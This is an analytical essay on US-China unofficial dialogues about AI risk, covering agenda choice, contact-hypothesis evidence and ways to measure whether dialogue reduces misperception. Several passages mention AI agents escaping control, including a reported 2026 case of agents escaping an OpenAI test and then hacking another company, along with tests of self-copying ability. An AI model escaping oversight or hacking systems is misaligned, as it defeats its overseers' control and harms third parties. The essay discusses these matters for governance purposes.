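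This mistake is easy to make with military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A retired Chinese officer might assure Americans at a meeting that commanders will always stay in control. He could believe this and be wrong, and the Americans would have no way to check.

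There is some evidence against Fedasiuk's view. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI. It would be harder for a government to fake a large body of research, which foreign scientists can test, than to order officials to give worried speeches. Even Center, who is very critical of China's conduct in Geneva, says a group of Chinese researchers now takes the risks more seriously.

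But these facts concern researchers, and Fedasiuk's suspicion is about the motives behind China's public statements. An American can truthfully report that many Chinese scientists worry about losing control of AI, but would be wrong to conclude that the Politburo would accept a slower pace or that Chinese companies must be careful. DeepSeek's documents for its V4 model, for example, left out safeguards common in American laboratories.

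A decision that cost a company money would be better evidence than another statement. Fedasiuk's explanation would look much less likely if a leading Chinese company delayed a profitable model because the model had failed a safety test, whether by choice or because a regulator forced it to. If companies kept releasing models that had failed their own tests, the explanation would look more likely.

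The columnist in The Korea Times recommends that both sides aim for visibility instead of trust. Each would learn what the other fears and how it is responding, without having to believe in the other's goodwill. An American expert could follow this advice by reporting separately what she saw, what Chinese colleagues told her, and what she concluded.

### Choosing safer subjects

Organisers can reduce these dangers by choosing the agenda carefully. Guest and Williams in effect ask whether a useful discussion of each subject would need technical details that aren't public, and whether it would reveal anything unpublished about what either side's systems can do. A subject is fairly safe if the answer to both questions is no.

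Many subjects pass, including lessons from each country's AI rules, good practice for developers, red lines, new international institutions, and ways to keep dangerous models from spreading to other countries. So do a few technical fields that make a model safer without making it much more useful, such as detecting unusual behaviour. Guest and Williams reached these judgements by reasoning rather than by observing meetings. They left out the danger that participants become easier targets for spies, and did not weigh a subject's risks against its benefits.

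They also divide tests of dangerous abilities into two groups. Tests for "offensive" abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, are too sensitive to share in detail. Testers often use special prompts or extra training to bring out the worst a model can do, so a description of the test can also serve as instructions. Tests for "evasive" abilities, such as copying itself to another computer, are safer to share, because a government has little use for a system that escapes its control. This distinction looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because the agents that escaped OpenAI's test in 2026 went on to hack another company. A good test for escape may therefore also be a guide to hacking.

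In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues graded four areas of technical work on whether cooperation would advance the most capable AI, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. The grades are expert judgements based on the literature.

| Area of work | Advances the most capable AI | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
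|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems or chips) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (shared procedures and good practice) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of what a model can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

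Protocols appear safest to work on together because they mostly record what everybody already knows. Verification also appears relatively safe because the two sides can agree in advance what to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries observe one another's territory from the air but limited how much detail their cameras could record. A partner could still hide a flaw in a verification tool in order to cheat later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

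A subject that is harmless to discuss may still interest nobody. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, drawn from governments, companies and legal scholars, then marked 430 passages and graded how much the two countries' views overlapped on each subject.

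They found strong overlap on the need for reliable systems, telling users how a system works, using AI to improve safety, and consulting many groups. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model testing and the labelling of AI-generated content, and weak on privacy, liability and disclosing information about AI systems. They recommend that governments discuss tests with national security implications, standards bodies work on reliability, and Track 2 meetings compare newer ideas, such as rules that apply once a model's training uses a certain amount of computing power.

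These grades are dated because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. They also acknowledge that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable. If both countries already want reliable AI and each knows the other does, a meeting on reliability would correct few false beliefs.

Some organisers may want better-informed participants as well as better topics. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends bringing more technical experts into Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks, with help from US national laboratories. Although these experts know more secrets, they are also better at recognising when a conversation is approaching one.

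### Incident notification or detailed tests?

An organiser with one day might have to choose between two sessions. In the first, participants would work out how the two countries should notify each other of AI incidents. In the second, engineers would explain in detail how they test whether a model can break into a computer network. The choice is realistic because Bessent expects the official dialogue to cover both subjects.

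The notification session passes both of Guest and Williams's questions if participants discuss only invented incidents. They can decide what counts as serious, who should call whom, and how soon, without mentioning any real system. Bucknall and colleagues class standards for reporting incidents as protocols, a category they rate as minimal risk on every count. Participants could still reveal some information. If one side insisted on leaving out agents that escape but do no damage, the other might guess that it had had several such escapes.

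The testing session fails both questions. An engineer can hardly explain how she gets a model to reveal its full hacking ability without teaching her listeners to do the same, and the difficulty of her tests would suggest how good her company's models are. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts those teams use to draw out sensitive data. That limit would make the session much safer but less useful to the engineers.

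The method of Siddiqui and colleagues would rank testing above notification, because their documents show moderate overlap on testing but only weak overlap on disclosing information, the category closest to notification. Notification is still the better choice for an unofficial meeting. Weak overlap in 2024 did not mean that the two governments would refuse, as they have since agreed to set up an incident channel. Siddiqui and colleagues would also leave tests of hacking ability to governments.

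But it would teach the participants little about the other country's intentions. Consider again the government that thinks it 60% likely that its rival is racing. A racing country would willingly help to design a notification form, since it also wants to avoid a war over an accident. If it would do so 90% of the time, and a country that isn't racing 95% of the time, cooperation on the form should lower the government's estimate only from 60% to 59%. If a racing country would share detailed tests and their results 30% of the time, and a country that isn't racing 80% of the time, sharing them would lower the estimate from 60% to 36%.

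A subject is often safe because a country can discuss it without revealing its plans or abilities. Guest and Williams therefore count clarifying governments' intentions among the riskier subjects, although they think it could build trust and prevent dangerous miscalculation. An organiser who kept to the safest subjects could help Beijing and Washington handle an escaped AI agent correctly but leave each believing that the other was racing.

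## Can anyone measure whether dialogue reduces misperception?

To find out whether a meeting changed anyone's mind about the AI race, its organiser would need to know what the participants believed before it, what they believed afterwards, and what they would have believed if they had not attended. The organiser would also have to define success. Warmer feelings, more accurate beliefs and changed policy are easily confused, but each can happen without the others. An American engineer may come home from Beijing fond of her Chinese colleagues but just as wrong as before about how their government handles accidents. Or she may learn something true and alarming, and trust China less as a result.

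Psychologists have run hundreds of studies on feelings. Experiments on accuracy are newer and mostly concern domestic politics. The evidence on policy comes largely from interviews and case studies.

### Warmer feelings

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice if the two groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of the authorities. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar (2023) write in *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review for the United States Institute of Peace, that much of dialogue practice is based on this "contact hypothesis".

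The best-known evidence that contact between groups reduces prejudice is *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), which pooled 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. According to *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2024), the meta-analysis found that contact was associated with an average of 0.43 standard deviations less prejudice. If prejudice follows a bell curve, an effect of that size would make a typical person who had contact less prejudiced than about 67% of people who had none.

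Most of the 515 studies were surveys, however, and tolerant people may seek out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp tested for this by comparing studies according to how much choice participants had in whether to have contact, and concluded that self-selection did not explain the result. They also found larger effects in the more rigorous studies.

Paluck, Green and Green (2019) were stricter, keeping only the 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day after it began. The average effect was still 0.39 standard deviations, and 24 of the 27 comparisons favoured contact. But the larger experiments found smaller effects, which often means that researchers never published small studies with disappointing results. In the three experiments with analysis plans written in advance, the average effect was 0.016, practically nothing. No experiment on racial or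 ethnic contact included anyone over 25.

Lowe later reviewed 34 experiments that had been registered in advance, with 35,391 participants in 20 countries, and looked only at the main outcomes researchers had named beforehand. Contact by itself improved these outcomes by 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations, and he could not rule out zero. It seemed to improve behaviour and attitudes towards the individuals people had met (0.16, though this estimate is imprecise) more than towards the group as a whole (0.03). In one experiment, Iraqi Christians who played football on mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later, but no more likely to visit a restaurant in the mainly Muslim city of Mosul.

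Something similar could easily happen in a security dialogue. A retired American general may completely trust the Chinese officers he has dined with for ten years, while his government's mistaken belief is about serving commanders whom neither he nor its officials have met.

Students and recruits also differ from security experts, which makes the results hard to apply to them. The experts already know a good deal about the other country, so a few days of talk may add little, and many have careers that reward suspicion. Their mistakes may not come from prejudice, since a Pentagon planner can have close Chinese friends and still overestimate how many missiles China has. Lowe's figures are a reason not to assume that meetings make people friendlier to a whole country, but they provide very little evidence on whether meetings make experts better informed.

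### More accurate beliefs

Some participants in unofficial talks in the Middle East and South Asia came away with a more negative view of their adversary. Dalia Dassa Kaye reported this in *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study for RAND, an American research organisation. If the adversary really was more hostile than the participants had thought, the talks had reduced misperception, even though an organiser who measured goodwill would count those cases as failures.

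Experiments on American party politics come closer to measuring this, because researchers can compare participants' perceptions with the true figures. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, in *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence* (2022), asked Democrats and Republicans how much the other party's supporters approved of political violence. Participants overestimated that approval by 245% to 442%. When the researchers gave some of them the real figures, those participants' own support for violence fell by 37%, a small absolute change because few people supported violence to begin with. The effect was still detectable about a month later. The studies had 4,741 participants in total.

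Politicians also seem to respond to correction. Druckman and colleagues (2023) found that correcting American legislators' false beliefs about people in the other party reduced the legislators' own support for undemocratic practices. This is better evidence for dialogue than the research on students, since legislators hold power and have reasons to think badly of their opponents.

Results from a legislature may not carry over to a ministry of defence. The corrections worked because a pollster could ask thousands of Democrats what they thought and report the answer, but nobody can poll the Politburo. An American voter may also trust an American pollster, whereas a Chinese official has good reason to wonder who produced a reassuring figure about American intentions. Such corrections would work best on beliefs about large groups that outsiders can survey, such as AI researchers, and worst on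 beliefs about what a few leaders plan to do.

Dialogues usually ask participants to see a problem as the other side sees it. This can work within a country. Lowe describes an experiment in Florida in which canvassers held short doorstep conversations that encouraged residents to imagine the situation of transgender people. Tolerance rose by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and stayed higher for at least three months. It made little difference whether the canvasser was transgender, so the conversation mattered more than contact with a transgender person.

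Asking people to take a rival country's perspective may backfire. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. People in both countries reasoned as the security dilemma predicts. Taking the other country's perspective helped less than scholars had assumed, and could make things worse when people felt that their own country's identity or goals were under threat. An American who imagines how Beijing sees the US chip controls may conclude that Beijing is frightened, or that it must be planning to retaliate.

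None of these experiments tested what Americans and Chinese believe about each other's AI. The participants in the US-China experiments were ordinary citizens who filled in a questionnaire and could not question anyone from the other country. An expert who can argue with a Chinese colleague for three days might form more accurate beliefs, or might only become more confident.

### Changed policy

Researchers cannot assign governments to dialogues at random, so they have mostly asked the people involved what happened. Kaye studied unofficial security meetings on the Middle East in the 1990s, when about 750 people, including about 200 from the military, took part in roughly 100 meetings. She concluded that such talks rarely produce dramatic shifts in policy, though they change how influential people think about security. The ideas often failed to spread beyond the participants, partly because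 supporting cooperation with an enemy was dangerous at home.

Her strongest examples of influence come from South Asia. India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and military exercises after unofficial groups had discussed both ideas. This timing is consistent with the talks having helped, but Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of missile launches, so Indian and Pakistani officials could have found the idea without the unofficial groups. An unofficial group also promoted a gas pipeline from Iran through Pakistan to India. The governments took up the proposal in official talks, but India later withdrew.

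Esra Çuhadar, a Turkish political scientist, compared cases more systematically in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (2009). She studied four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian projects, some about water and some about Jerusalem. They affected the process of official negotiations more than the outcome. She found only one project that influenced the outcome, and in that case the participants had worked hard to pass on their ideas, the negotiators were open to outside advice, and the leaders wanted progress. She also found that projects faced a serious obstacle when their ideas or people reached only one side's negotiating team. Four projects are too few to show how often these conditions occur together.

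In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) reviewed 79 Israeli-Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004 and talked to about 40 people who ran such work. Most organisers of elite meetings had chosen influential participants with care, but most had only a vague idea of how those participants would change anything at home, and little interest in learning how official decisions were made. They held firm but contradictory beliefs about what works, which nobody had tested. One recommended inviting only elites, another wanted technical experts with political connections, and a third thought journalists mattered most.

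One Israeli organisation did have a plan for passing on the results of its dialogue on the future of Jerusalem. It took them to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators tried out some of the ideas in the negotiations. Evidence of transfer is rarely clearer than this, because the route from the dialogue to the negotiation is known. The summit still failed, so we can infer little about the final result even from a documented success at passing on ideas.

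More recent reviews reach much the same conclusion. Fisher and colleagues write that most dialogues appear to have changed participants, but that some gains disappear after people go home, especially if the conflict continues. They found few randomised studies, and most of the research on policy consists of single case studies. Inclusive Peace (2023), a peacebuilding organisation, sensibly suggests asking what was passed on, who received it and how. Its findings for Yemen and Syria rest on interviews and workshops with organisers, donors and participants, many of whom have a stake in the answers.

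### Why success stories are weak evidence

Peter Jones, who studies unofficial diplomacy at the University of Ottawa, asks how anyone can gauge success in what is usually a "long-term, hidden process" (quoted in the University of Ottawa's *Unofficial diplomacy*). Confidentiality makes people franker, but it also hides evidence of what the dialogue achieved. An official may use an idea without knowing which meeting it came from, and an outsider can't ask the person who first suggested it. Secrecy also skews public accounts toward success, because participants who think they helped bring about an agreement have a reason to say so, while any who misled their own governments probably don't know they did.

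The people who attend are not typical either. Nearly half of the practitioners whom Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed worried about the "usual suspects", the same people attending repeatedly, most of them already in favour of peace-building. Suppose 80% of Americans leaving a meeting say that Chinese experts take AI safety seriously, compared with 50% of American AI experts generally. If 78% of them already thought so when they arrived, the share rose by only two points during the meeting, and the rest of the 30-point gap existed beforehand.

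Surveying participants before and after a dialogue would fix that problem, but there would still be no comparison group. Beliefs also change because of the news. An American who attended meetings in August and December 2026 would have learned in between that the two presidents had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but so would Americans who did not attend. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* proposes assessing a dialogue at several points in time. This would help organisers notice when a dialogue is going wrong, but they would still have to guess how much of any improvement came from the dialogue.

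The effect of dialogue on policy is even harder to measure. Nobody can observe whether Biden and Xi would have made their 2024 nuclear statement without the unofficial talks. Nadim Rouhana acknowledged in his chapter of the National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) that it may be infeasible to measure the long-term effects of dialogue directly. He is probably right about treaties and wars, but beliefs are easier to measure because people can write them down.

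### A test that organisers could run

An organiser could ask people to predict what the other side will say and do. Suppose she has 20 American places at a meeting and finds 40 suitable Americans. She draws lots for the places, promises the other 20 a seat at a later meeting, and compares how well the two groups predict. Comparing people who accept an invitation with people who decline would be simpler but less reliable, because those who decline may be busier, more senior or more sceptical, and any of these could affect how well they predict.

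Shortly before and shortly after the meeting, all 40 privately answer the same yes-or-no questions by giving a probability. Some questions are about the Chinese experts, such as whether more than half of them will say that a company must report an escaped AI agent that did no damage. The Chinese experts' own secret replies determine the correct answer. Other questions are about Beijing's next steps, such as whether China will publish its final list of AI export controls by the end of June 2027. The Chinese participants can answer similar questions about American experts and policy.

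Both kinds of question are necessary. If the Chinese experts only repeated the official line, an American who had learned it would predict their answers very well but might still misjudge what Beijing would do.

Officials should take part in the study too, since a dialogue can inform its participants without informing anyone in government. Half of the officials, again chosen by lot, would hear from the participants soon after the meeting. The other half would hear from them only after everyone had answered the questions a second time. Comparing the two halves' second answers would test whether what participants learn reaches officials and changes their views.

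Forecasters commonly score such predictions by squaring the error, so lower scores are better. If an American gives an 80% chance to something that doesn't happen, she scores 0.8², or 0.64. If she lowers her estimate to 40% after the meeting, she scores 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The averages in this table are invented.

| Group | Score before | Score after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
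| Attended the meeting | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lost the draw | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Officials briefed by participants | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Officials not yet briefed | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The people who stayed at home improved by 0.04, perhaps because they read the news. The meeting therefore seems to have added 0.06 for those who went. It added nothing for the officials, who ended up no more accurate than someone who answers 50% to every question. An organiser with these results should work on improving the briefings rather than the discussions.

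One meeting would not settle the question. If individual improvements typically varied by about 0.10 around their average, a gap of 0.06 between two groups of 20 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If the same gap appeared over three meetings, with a total of 60 people in each group, that probability would fall to about 0.1%. Each meeting would need different questions, because a whole group can be lucky about the same event.

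Asking everyone how much they trust the other side would also be useful. If trust rose while the predictions got worse, the meeting would have produced the false confidence that critics of dialogue fear.

A trial that chooses participants by lottery would face practical difficulties. American officials' predictions about Beijing would interest Chinese intelligence, so the officials' own department should score them and release only the averages. Participants may pass on what they learned to colleagues who lost the draw, which would make the meeting look less useful than it was. The largest problem is that the Chinese authorities can decide who travels and would be unlikely to leave that choice to a lottery. The organiser might then be able to test only the Americans, and would not learn whether Beijing's beliefs had become more accurate.

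Organisers could test whether a dialogue influences officials by randomising when officials hear its proposals, even though they can't randomise governments. Suppose a dialogue produces 12 proposals of roughly equal merit that officials have not yet considered. The participants brief officials on six of them, chosen at random, and on the other six a year later. If five of the first six appear in official proposals during that year, and only one of the others does, the briefings probably made a difference. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 4% of the time. The organisers would have to leave urgent proposals out of the experiment, because officials shouldn't have to wait a year to learn, for example, whom to call when an AI agent escapes.
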